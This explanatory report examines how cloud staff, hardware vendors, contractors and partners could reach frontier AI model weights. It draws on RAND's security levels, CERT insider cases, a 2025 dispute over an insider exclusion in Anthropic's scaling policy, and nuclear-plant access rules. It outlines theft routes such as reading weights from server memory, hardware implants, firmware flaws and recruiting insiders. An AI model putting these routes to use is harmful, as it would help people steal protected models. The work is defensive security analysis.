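# Cloud Staff, Contractors and Commercial Partners as Insiders with Access to Frontier AI Model Weights

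## Who outside an AI company can reach its model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns during training and uses to turn a question into an answer. The weights of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the company that trained it. The developer often does not own the machines that hold the weights. Cloud companies rent out servers and employ the people who run them, chip makers write the low-level software inside those servers, contractors test models before release, and some business partners run their own copies. An insider is a person whose authorized access or position gives them an advantage in stealing or damaging an asset. A third-party insider has that advantage while working for someone other than the asset's owner.

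Theft of weights worries security specialists because training a model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that class cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief would also need the architecture (the layout of the network), but may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. The developer's usage limits and monitoring do not apply to a stolen copy, and nobody can recall it. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

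A thief may not need the complete file. Models still perform decently with each weight rounded to four bits, and many models consist of partly separate sub-networks, so a quarter of the weights might carry a dangerous capability. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the "effective" size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file's size.

Copies of the weights exist wherever the model runs. RAND lists five such settings: the clusters that train the model, the research systems on which staff adjust it, the company's internal deployment, the servers that answer the public, and "on-premises" deployment, in which a separate organization runs the model independently. A popular model needs many copies at once because many machines share the work of answering users. Nobody keeps track of some copies, such as backups, snapshots left over from training, or a file that a researcher duplicated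 for a week's work and forgot. Attackers look for these leftovers. Uber kept backups of user data in a test environment with weaker protection than its main systems, and intruders got in there.

### Five kinds of access

Permission to read the weights is the most direct kind of access, and hardly anyone needs it. Most work on a model requires only its answers or limited signals from inside it, so RAND recommends that even trusted researchers use software that never gives them the weight file. For a well-defended company, it suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code against the weights with a cap on output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted on limits in the low tens, while others thought cuts of that size unnecessary or unworkable.

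An administrator of the host machine may be able to read the weights without having been given permission to. Encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to work on decrypted numbers. While the model runs, the weights therefore normally sit readable in memory, where an administrator with full rights over the machine can inspect them. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory, is meant to prevent this. Before releasing any keys, the owner checks an attestation, which is a signed statement from the chip about what it is running. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was important but did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. RAND was also uneasy about "break glass" accounts, which give a few administrators or legal staff every relevant key for use in an emergency.

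Physical access leads to access to information more often than people expect. An intruder, or a technician with a legitimate reason to be in the room, can attach a small device and leave. When an authorized user next unlocks the system, the device records a password or runs its own code, so encryption alone does not solve the problem. A cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer cost $180 at the time of RAND's report. The visitor does not need a computer-related job. Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London.

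Someone who controls the hardware, or the firmware built into it, doesn't need to visit the data center to reach the weights. RAND singled out network cards and graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, as a particularly large gap in security auditing. In January 2024 researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read another's private graphics-processor memory, possibly including model weights. That flaw was accidental, but some are introduced deliberately. For decades the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption it sold to governments.

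Query access, the ability to send prompts and read answers, does not give direct access to the weights. However, researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the matrices that translate between words and numbers. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A customer can also train a similar model on a model's answers, but this does not recover the original weights.

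The four main groups of outsiders hold these kinds of access in different mixtures. Contracts vary, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Outside group | Read the weights | Administer the host | Touch the machine | Control hardware or firmware | Send queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud operations staff | No permission | Some staff | Data-center technicians | Partly, through updates and replacement parts | As any customer |
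| Hardware vendors | No permission | Sometimes, during support work | On repair visits | Yes | As any customer |
| Testing and labeling contractors | No | No | No | No | Yes, sometimes before release |
| Licensed partners with their own copy | Yes, unless the developer seals the copy | Yes | Yes | Partly, as buyers of the equipment | Yes |

Attackers can use the access in one cell of such a table to gain the access in another. The thieves who took customers' payment data from the retailer Target got into its network with a heating and air-conditioning contractor's login. The intruders who breached the US Office of Personnel Management, exposing tens of millions of background-check records, used a credential stolen from a subcontractor. A labeling contractor with an account on the developer's internal network could likewise be much closer to the weights than one who only types prompts into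 a web page.

### Who counts as an insider

Definitions of insiders in the insider-threat field generally include people who are not employees. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) lists contractors and "trusted business partners" alongside full-time, part-time and temporary employees. It covers both current and former members of each group, and both accidental and deliberate harm.

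In practice, RAND's recommendations treat a narrower group as insiders. Its insider program, which follows guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. For suppliers whose staff or software could reach sensitive material, RAND instead asks that the supplier match the developer's own level of security. The developer therefore assesses the supplier as a firm, and the supplier decides whether to vet individual workers, such as the technician who replaces a failed processor.

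Nuclear security specialists distinguish between passive insiders, who only supply information, active insiders, who take part in the act, and colluding insiders, who work with other people inside or outside the organization. Collusion matters for weights because it can defeat limits that would stop one person. RAND gives the example of a monthly output quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. At that rate, a single researcher would need about 83 years to copy out a one-terabyte model. Fifty researchers acting together, or one attacker with fifty stolen accounts, would need 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the file were enough. Together, the fifty quotas would also far exceed the ceiling RAND suggests for such an interface, which is under 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. The two examples are therefore consistent only if the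 company also enforces the overall ceiling.

In nuclear security, the design basis threat is a written description of the attackers, including insiders, that a facility must be able to defeat. Operators plan their guards, barriers and vetting around that description rather than around every attacker they can imagine.

### RAND's security levels

The nearest equivalent for model weights is the scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND introduced in its 2024 report. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. It used interviews with 32 experts to estimate how likely each class was to succeed with each method, and set out defenses against each class. It offered these as rough benchmarks and said they were not a compliance standard.

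| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Ordinary cloud data centers with guards suffice |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | The security team reviews all new vendors; data centers restrict and log visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | No third-party service has access to the weights; no machine holding them also serves another cloud customer |
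| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Third parties never enter the protected setup; the hardware has at least a room of its own; the company vets its investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works alone with the system; only exceptionally reliable sources supply hardware and software |

RAND's security levels account for insiders only from SL3 upward. RAND left them out of the threat model for SL2 while calling them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a company can fully meet the SL2 benchmark and still be vulnerable to its own staff and, presumably, to other organizations' staff. RAND's experts gave an attempt to recruit an insider by bribery or persuasion a 60 to 80 percent chance of success for the SL3 class of attacker, and more than 80 percent for the most capable states. They rated planting a trained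 candidate in a job as harder, giving only the most capable states a chance above 80 percent and crime syndicates 20 percent or less. These estimates are for a single operation against an average technology company with basic defenses, and they count real progress toward the weights as success, even if the attacker is still far from obtaining them.

Recruitment is feasible partly because the recruiter can lie about who he is. He can tell someone who wants AI development to slow down that stealing the weights will serve that cause. RAND made this argument about employees, but it applies equally to people the AI company doesn't employ.

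RAND lists vendors with access to a company's information as a separate entry. An attacker who breaks into a vendor can take the customer's data even if the two networks are not connected. Attackers can also use vendors to reach the customer's own systems. According to press reports that RAND cites, the planners of the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside with a USB drive, and attacked five vendors as preparation.

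At SL1 and SL2, using a cloud provider improves security, because a standard cloud data center has better guards and locks than most companies could arrange for themselves. From SL3 upward, standard cloud service starts to fall short. RAND wanted a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, and it suspected that standard cloud service could not reach SL4, though a "boutique" service perhaps could. On-premises deployment is even harder to reconcile with a rule that no third party may reach the weights, because the partner owns the building. For SL5, RAND proposed a sealed, tamper-resistant device that runs the model and cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device, and it judged SL5 as a whole unachievable in 2024.

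RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical intrusion, supply chains and the recruitment of people, which are the routes that matter most for outside staff. They also disagreed about the upper levels of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

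*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the scale from weights to know-how, meaning the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. It lists 44 routes of attack and defines five insight security levels, which a company adds on top of the levels for weights. Know-how is held in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of it can be picked up from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A contractor with no access to any server that holds weights can therefore still be a risk, for example by attending a meeting where someone explains how the next model works.

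The people whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. In the 2024 estimates for weights, by contrast, bribery was infeasible for the two weakest classes of attacker. The newer report's main remedy is compartmentalization, so that few people know a complete technique. Insider-threat programs begin at the third security level, as they do for weights. That level also adds supply-chain assurance measures, and the fourth and fifth could require a company to compartmentalize its supply chain too. A person who obtains the weights can also work out some of the techniques behind them.

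### Insider cases among business partners

CERT, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, collects cases of insider crime. No comparable public record exists of outsiders stealing frontier weights, so the best evidence on how outside staff misbehave comes from other industries. In *Spotlight On*, Weiland, Moore and colleagues (2010) found 45 cases in CERT's database of more than 300 in which the insider came from a "trusted business partner". They defined this as an outside firm or individual contracted to perform a service that requires authorized access to the client's data, critical files or internal systems. They excluded relationships in which the victim is simply a customer, as with a bank. A cloud provider fits this definition awkwardly because the AI developer is a customer but puts its most critical file on the provider's machines. AI companies and their critics now dispute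 whether cloud staff are insiders.

Thirty-four of the 45 were individual contractors, consultants or temporary staff. Most held technical jobs, and their typical offense was sabotage, usually in revenge for a lost contract or a permanent job they didn't get. (The report gives the share motivated by revenge as 66 percent in one place and 53 percent in another.) About six in ten used access they should not have had, such as a secret account or a login that nobody had closed after they left. The other 11 worked for firms that ran a whole function for the client, such as claims processing or a help desk. Most of them held non-technical jobs, and all used access that the client had granted. Most committed fraud for money, and none committed sabotage.

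Copying weights would count as theft of intellectual property, which accounts for only about ten of the 45 cases. One of those shows how access can pass down a chain of contractors. A telecommunications company hired a law firm, which hired a document-imaging company. An employee there unofficially brought in his nephew to help with the copying, and the nephew posted the telecommunications company's trade secrets online. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), a later set of slides from the same center, describes what appears to be the same case and puts the loss at about $25 million. According to the slides, the imaging company did not know about the nephew, and the law firm did not know who had access to its client's information.

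In another case from the slides, a firm that provided computer support to a government agency fired an angry systems administrator on a Friday and did not tell the agency. Over the weekend he used an account he had set up earlier to disable the agency's server, and the systems stayed down for 12 hours. An asset's owner can cut off its own employee within minutes of firing him, but it relies on a contractor to report when the contractor fires someone. Weiland and colleagues therefore recommended contracts that require notice when key staff leave. They also wanted partners to investigate their own employees much as the client investigates its staff, and to pass the same terms on to subcontractors.

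Business partners made up 20 percent of the insiders in CERT's collection by 2019, up from at most 15 percent in 2010. Among these business partners, the share employed by outsourcing firms rose from 24 percent to 59 percent. These increases may not reflect a real trend, because the slides give no total number of cases and warn that categories and definitions change over time.

The sample is also limited to incidents in the United States that were public, malicious and detected, most of which ended in court. It does not count the contractors who had access and did nothing wrong. Weiland and colleagues contrasted their figures with a survey in which senior executives called contractors and temporary staff their greatest internal risk, pointing out that regular employees committed most of the crimes in the sample. Because a company usually has many more employees than contractors, this comparison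 cannot show which group is riskier per person. The 2019 slides also cover only fraud, sabotage, misuse and theft of intellectual property. The data would therefore omit the kind of insider SL4 and SL5 exist to stop, such as a technician who copied files for a foreign intelligence service and was never caught.

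## Claude in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers: the dispute over who is an insider

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells access to them through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Copies of the weights therefore run in data centers that are owned by Anthropic's competitors in AI and staffed by people Anthropic doesn't employ. In November 2025 this arrangement led to a public argument over whether Anthropic was keeping a written promise about theft. The argument was partly about whether a cloud provider's employee is an "insider" and partly about whether such an employee could take the weights.

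### The promise in version 2.2

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary rules, which tie its precautions to how dangerous its models are. Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, covered, among others, models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

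For such a model, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, "corporate espionage teams", internal employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded state programs that specifically target it, as well as about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks on flaws that have no patch yet. If Anthropic could not show that it met the standard, it had to restrict the model's deployment and further scaling.

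A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrowed Anthropic's promise to guarding against "basic" insiders, who do not have even temporary access to the systems that process weights. The footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. Version 2.2 introduced this exclusion. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

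Anthropic argued in the changelog that the weapons danger arises when large numbers of people can use a model without its safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that generally defeats the safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft did not change the risk much. But a developer can patch a jailbreak after discovering it, whereas a single theft could give everyone permanent access to a model without safeguards.

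Anthropic also undertook to document how its models would meet the criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", such as an Amazon data center. It would publish only summaries, without the sensitive details.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, set out the case against Anthropic in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He published it on the day Anthropic announced that Claude would also run in Microsoft's data centers, one to two months after sending the company a similar text.

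Habryka began with the list of attackers. He reasoned that if Anthropic promised protection from corporate espionage teams, that included any such team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because Anthropic had made no exception for them.

Amazon and Google offer Claude in many of their cloud regions, so Habryka inferred that copies of the weights sit in a large number of ordinary data centers, without the extra precautions of government clouds. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or entry logs that the provider could not alter. He based all of this on where Claude is sold, which is reasonable because a provider has to run the model somewhere, but there is no public list of the sites or their defenses.

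A senior executive who wanted the weights could give a team almost unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude. Someone could edit the entry log, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of the model started on a different machine.

A running model's weights are normally readable in memory, so Habryka argued that a competent team with physical access could extract them without much difficulty. He cited an Anthropic paper on running models under confidential computing, which set out the protections a data center would need. He wrote that most of these protections were not standard practice, and concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy.

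He had long thought the security promises unrealistically ambitious. He mainly wanted to know whether the policy meant anything, and he did not call the hosting reckless. In a postscript, he guessed that Microsoft's data centers were easier to break into than the other two companies', so ordinary outside attackers might succeed there too. He was "really not confident" of that and gave no evidence beyond reputation.

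Anthropic might have defended itself by citing its exception for about ten very capable non-state groups. Habryka rejected this defense, arguing that the theft would need no unknown flaws and that, if companies like Amazon and Google qualified, far more than ten organizations would. His first point seems mistaken, because Anthropic defined the exception by a group's capabilities, regardless of the method it uses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could plausibly be among the ten most capable groups. In their replies, Anthropic's staff relied instead on the exclusion of insiders.

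Habryka also guessed, without supporting data, that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three providers had a capable espionage team and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would judge an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

To show how a theft might pay, Habryka supposed that 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stealing Claude would make Microsoft 10 percent more likely to have it, and that the chance of getting caught was below 10 percent. If "10 percent more likely" means ten percentage points, the expected gain is 3 percent of the company's value. At a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the theft would break even if getting caught cost the company 30 percent of its value. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur, replied on Twitter that the damage would far exceed any gain and that the executives responsible would go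 to prison. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, which had cheated on emissions tests despite the consequences. But his calculation treats the company as the one deciding, when the executive who gives the order would personally risk prison and most of the gain would go to shareholders.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied in a comment under Habryka's post. He wrote that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment in which it deploys models, including cloud environments, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant a provider could not extract the weights even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

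Clinton's two answers are compatible, since Anthropic can apply the same standard in every data center even if that standard does not cover the attacker Habryka described. Clinton did not claim in either answer that the attack would fail.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, first wrote that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because of the May change. He thought it natural to treat everyone with authorized access as one category, whoever employs them, and found some support for this in the definition used by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. He wrote that such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons, and that a company has selfish reasons to limit their number and vet them. He doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft while AI was near its current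 abilities.

Karnofsky's view also rested on the harm he had in mind, which at the capability level in question was mainly terrorism by individuals or small groups. He did not think a cloud company with a stolen copy of Claude would add much to that danger, though he allowed that it might with more capable AI. His argument is fair if the thief is an executive who wants to study a rival's model in secret, but weaker if the thief is a technician who wants money, because he might sell the file to anyone.

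Habryka objected that the footnote was about access to *systems* that process weights. Data-center managers can physically reach those systems and can probably log in to some of the same machines. Karnofsky then conceded that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around, he was not sure why the footnote had the broader wording.

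He also said that he considered partner employees to be in-scope attackers if they had physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

### Which disagreements were about wording

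Three readings of the footnote came up in the exchange, and they place people differently:

| Who counts as an "insider" | Anthropic staff with access to the weights | Partner staff with authorized access to the weights | Partner staff who can only reach the machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who work for Anthropic (Habryka) | Out of scope | In scope | In scope |
| Anyone with access to the systems, at any company (the footnote's literal test, extended to partners) | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
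| Anyone with authorized access to the weights (Karnofsky) | Out of scope | Out of scope | In scope |

General usage supports Karnofsky, since definitions such as Carnegie Mellon's include trusted business partners. But the text of version 2.2 supports Habryka. The footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. Its requirements for ASL-2, the level below, also put vendors under "supply chain" and the insider program under "workforce". Someone reading that document would reasonably conclude that a Google technician was not an insider.

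Habryka's other evidence was weaker. He had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and several chatbots, and they read "insider" as he did, but he had picked the people and framed the question. He was about 75 percent confident that a neutral referee would agree with him. Karnofsky remained unconvinced that his own reading was the odd one, though he was not confident about it either. A commenter searched RAND's report for the word "insider" and found little to settle the question. The report gives company employees as an example of insiders, which suggests that others could qualify, but almost everywhere it mentions only employees.

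The meaning of "insider" determines whether Anthropic broke a promise, but not whether a technician can copy Claude. By the end of the dispute, Habryka and Karnofsky both thought that version 2.2 required Anthropic to be protected against the largest group of outsiders, partner staff who could reach the machines but were not authorized to see the weights.

Their agreement did not clearly extend to executives. Habryka wondered whether the heads of these companies had "authorized access" simply because Anthropic could not use their computers otherwise. Karnofsky replied only that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

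### Could a provider's staff take the weights?

One commenter replied to Habryka that Amazon's servers are designed to prevent even the most privileged Amazon employees from logging in to a customer's data. The commenter argued that being near a server is different from having access to what it is processing. Habryka accepted the distinction but didn't think it helped, because someone with tools and unlimited time at an open machine doesn't need a login, and there is a long history of such attacks on hardware.

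In a related thread, another critic complained that Habryka had never named a control that would fail. The critic believed that Claude's weights were running in a locked-down part of the processor, with keys released only when needed, inside a guarded building. The critic also argued that the same providers run clouds for top-secret government work, so they presumably know how to stop insiders. Habryka replied that, as far as he knew, Claude was running in normal data centers. He offered to bet at two-to-one odds, with an independent expert they both trusted as judge.

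Habryka's view of hardware in general is well supported, and RAND's 2024 findings on physical access are consistent with it. But those findings don't show what protected Claude in November 2025. That protection depended on who held the keys, what the chips checked before accepting them, and how many people had to approve opening a rack. Anthropic and its providers know these details and have good reason not to publish them.

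The plot also needs more helpers than Habryka's description suggests. One person might have to change the log, another to change the network, and a third to handle the machine. An executive's order makes it easier to get physical access, but it also makes the plot harder to keep secret, because any of these people could report it.

Anthropic's policy page gives some evidence of its approach, listing ASL-3 security controls that the company planned in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Under this plan, nobody at the company would have standing, high-privilege access to the weights. Anyone who needed the weights would request temporary access, give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device, and wait for another employee's approval. Anthropic also planned to set out fake weights as bait for intruders.

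These controls work on people who go through Anthropic's own systems, but a technician who reads a running server's memory doesn't need to file a request. The list includes regular audits of Anthropic's cloud account settings and simulated attacks by outside testers, but no item specifically covers a provider's technicians or managers. Anthropic called the plan non-binding and kept it general, so its actual controls may go further.

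If the plan requires everyone who needs the weights to ask for temporary access, then everyone with a legitimate route to them "can request time-limited access" and counts as a sophisticated insider under the footnote. The 2025 exclusion would then cover all of them, however closely Anthropic watches them.

### How many people are involved

Habryka thought that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure because he thought that fewer people met the definition outside Anthropic than inside it, and he did not think that thousands of partner employees had authorized access to the weights. Habryka, however, was counting people who could get at the machines, not only those with authorized access. Neither showed how he reached his estimate.

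To see why the count matters, suppose that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. With 50 to 100 people, the expected number of thefts is 0.005 to 0.01 a year, or one every 100 to 200 years. With 2,000 to 3,000 people, it is 0.2 to 0.3 a year, or one every three to five years. Only the ratio is meaningful, because the theft rate is invented. The larger group would be expected to produce 20 to 60 times as many thefts.

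That ratio assumes that everyone is equally likely to try and to succeed, which is surely wrong. A person with authorized access might copy the weights with ordinary tools, whereas a technician would need equipment, skill and time alone with the machine. Suppose instead that 100 people with authorized access have the 1 in 10,000 rate and another 2,900 can only touch the hardware. The second group doubles the total risk if each member has a 1 in 290,000 chance of stealing the weights in a year. Technicians would therefore account for most of the risk unless defenses made each of them about thirty times less likely than an authorized person to steal the weights.

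The head count matters for the risk from lone thieves and from recruiters, who have more people to approach when more people have access. It matters little in Habryka's main scenario, in which a single executive gives an order. He later reduced his estimate of people with both opportunity and motive to hundreds, and perhaps only tens if only top executives count. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion, "a relatively small number of employees", is plausible for 50 or 100 people, but it would need a different argument for 3,000, most of whom it had not hired.

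### The policy since February 2026

Habryka had suggested three fixes, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major computing providers, a word other than "insider", or at least a definition of the term. Karnofsky said he would press for clarification or revision. He had also come to think that putting so much specific detail in the policy was probably a mistake.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed this detail. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, does not list the attackers in scope or define "insider." Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It is unclear from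 the text whether the 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders still limits those protections. The policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic addresses the thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

Habryka's charge would not apply to version 3.4, because Anthropic no longer promises there to withstand corporate espionage teams. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, still uses the old phrase about being highly protected against most attackers. In it, Anthropic (2026) says only that it hopes and expects its measures to be enough, and that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The research organization GovAI thinks it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also points out that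 the new Roadmap and Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Version 3.4 gives outsiders much less to compare with what they know of cloud data centers than version 2.2 gave Habryka.

Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are stricter. For AI that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, or automate the work of large research teams, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Ordinary cloud regions would not meet that standard, because RAND bars third parties from the protected setup. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level unilaterally.

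For automated research, Anthropic also recommends controls to stop "employees and contractors", including the chief executive, from getting around the company's rules for using its models. This wording covers people on a contract with the AI company, but it does not obviously cover the staff of a company that rents computers to it.

Under another recommendation, companies in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now also hosts Claude, develop their own AI models. If they joined such a regime, Anthropic would no longer need to plan for a theft ordered by one of their executives. That might be reasonable, provided the regime could detect cheating. A technician acting for himself or for a foreign government would remain a threat, because the regime binds his company, whose rules he is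 already breaking.

The policy makes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees it, responsible for reviewing major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. Anthropic also publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. The February 2026 edition lists controls against the theft of weights among the protections for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic rated the overall risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The report has an appendix of about two pages on the security of weights, next to another appendix that Anthropic redacted completely.

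Anthropic would probably redact details of its partner arrangements, since its stated reasons for withholding material include contractual obligations to third parties and the risk that attackers could exploit the information. But outside reviewers can see almost everything. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions would keep an outside researcher from judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also ask for one. A reviewer could say whether the controls on partner staff are adequate without describing them, which is close to the independent verdict that Habryka wanted to bet on.

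The Roadmap's main security goal is to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added platform security and the physical security of data centers to this goal. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centers and expands "bare-metal" deployments, in which a customer typically rents whole machines without the provider's usual software layer. Bare metal removes some of the provider's software from the path to the weights, but the provider's technicians still work in the building.

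Anthropic has also worked on longer-term projects. Its *Previous goals* (2026) lists a candidate from February 2026, a study of whether the company could use confidential computing throughout the research and development of its models. In April it chose two other projects: a small imitation of a highly secure research environment, with isolated networks, and a method of checking that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. The method helps protect against tampering with the weights but does not prevent someone from copying them.

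By October Anthropic had prototypes of both. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", although in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Most of the effort had gone into measuring how much such an environment would slow its staff. Anthropic reported that it had prioritized other work over the matching physical controls.

By January 1, 2027, Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by human and AI insiders. This goal covers Anthropic's internal environment. If a technician opened a server in an Amazon building, the first record of it would be in Amazon's logs.

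## Contractors and outage workers at nuclear plants

Nuclear power companies also rely on other firms' employees to work beside equipment that a malicious person could misuse, and they have spent decades deciding which of those people to trust. A reactor shuts down periodically for refueling and heavy maintenance, and for those few weeks the plant needs far more welders, scaffolders and inspectors than it employs. Hundreds of contract workers arrive for a refueling outage, according to company officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Al-Qaida suspect from NJ worked at 6 nuke plants* (2010). Many then move on to the next plant with an outage.

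Sharif Mobley, a laborer, worked at six nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He spent 76 weeks at the adjoining Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey, four weeks each at Peach Bottom and Limerick, and two weeks each at Three Mile Island and Calvert Cliffs. These figures come from the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010), which followed Mobley's arrest in Yemen as a suspected member of al-Qaeda.

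The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors and holds each plant's operator, the licensee, responsible for whom it lets in. Until 2003, temporary workers could start before their screening was complete, according to an industry spokesman. In January of that year, the NRC issued an order on access authorization, one of several security orders after the September 11 attacks. Today's rules are based on the permanent requirements it set in *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

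### How a worker gets in alone

Unescorted access lets a person enter a plant's protected area, the guarded zone around the reactor, without an approved person watching. People need further permission to enter the vital areas inside that zone, which contain equipment important for safety. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56) requires the licensee to have "high assurance" that each person with unescorted access is trustworthy and reliable, and does not pose an unreasonable risk of sabotaging the plant.

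The NRC requires the same checks regardless of who employs a person. They apply even to people who never visit the plant, if their job lets them take electronic actions, "either on site or remotely", that could harm its safety, security or emergency preparedness. Holden Karnofsky and Oliver Habryka argued over whether an insider is someone with authorized access to Claude's weights or someone who can reach the machines. The NRC would vet both, because either could do harm.

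An applicant first signs a consent form and discloses his personal history. He may withdraw his consent later, but other plants can see that he did. The licensee, or a contractor acting for it, confirms that his Social Security number is his own and, if he is a foreign national, that his claimed immigration status is correct. In early 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reminded licensees to use sources independent of the applicant for this. Commenters said that a federal immigration database can list people as ineligible for employment even though they may still lawfully do business. In response, the commission clarified that a plant may sometimes weigh several pieces of evidence instead.

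Investigators then check the applicant's last three years of work. They contact every employer from the most recent year. For the two years before that, they contact the employer he worked for longest in each calendar month. If a former employer doesn't answer within three business days, they record the failure and look for another source. They also examine his full credit history and speak to references, who cannot be close relatives or members of his household.

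A reviewing official at the licensee reads the applicant's entire criminal record from the FBI. The applicant also takes a standardized psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist sets the test's thresholds in advance and interviews anyone whose scores suggest a disturbance that might affect reliability. Armed guards, reactor operators, computer network administrators and others in the most critical jobs have an interview whatever their scores.

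The reviewing official can refuse an applicant at any point, but cannot approve one until all the information is in. That information is valid for 30 days. A refused applicant can learn the reasons, add information and ask for an impartial review by managers who were not involved, but must stay out of the plant in the meantime. The outside investigators and psychologists who handle these files must also pass checks.

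A separate set of rules, 10 CFR Part 26, covers drug and alcohol testing. Applicants take a drug test before they get access and then join a pool for random testing. Plants currently run one random test a year for every two people in the pool. About 25 to 30 percent of the drug-testing violations each year are attempts to cheat, usually by handing in a substitute specimen such as synthetic urine.

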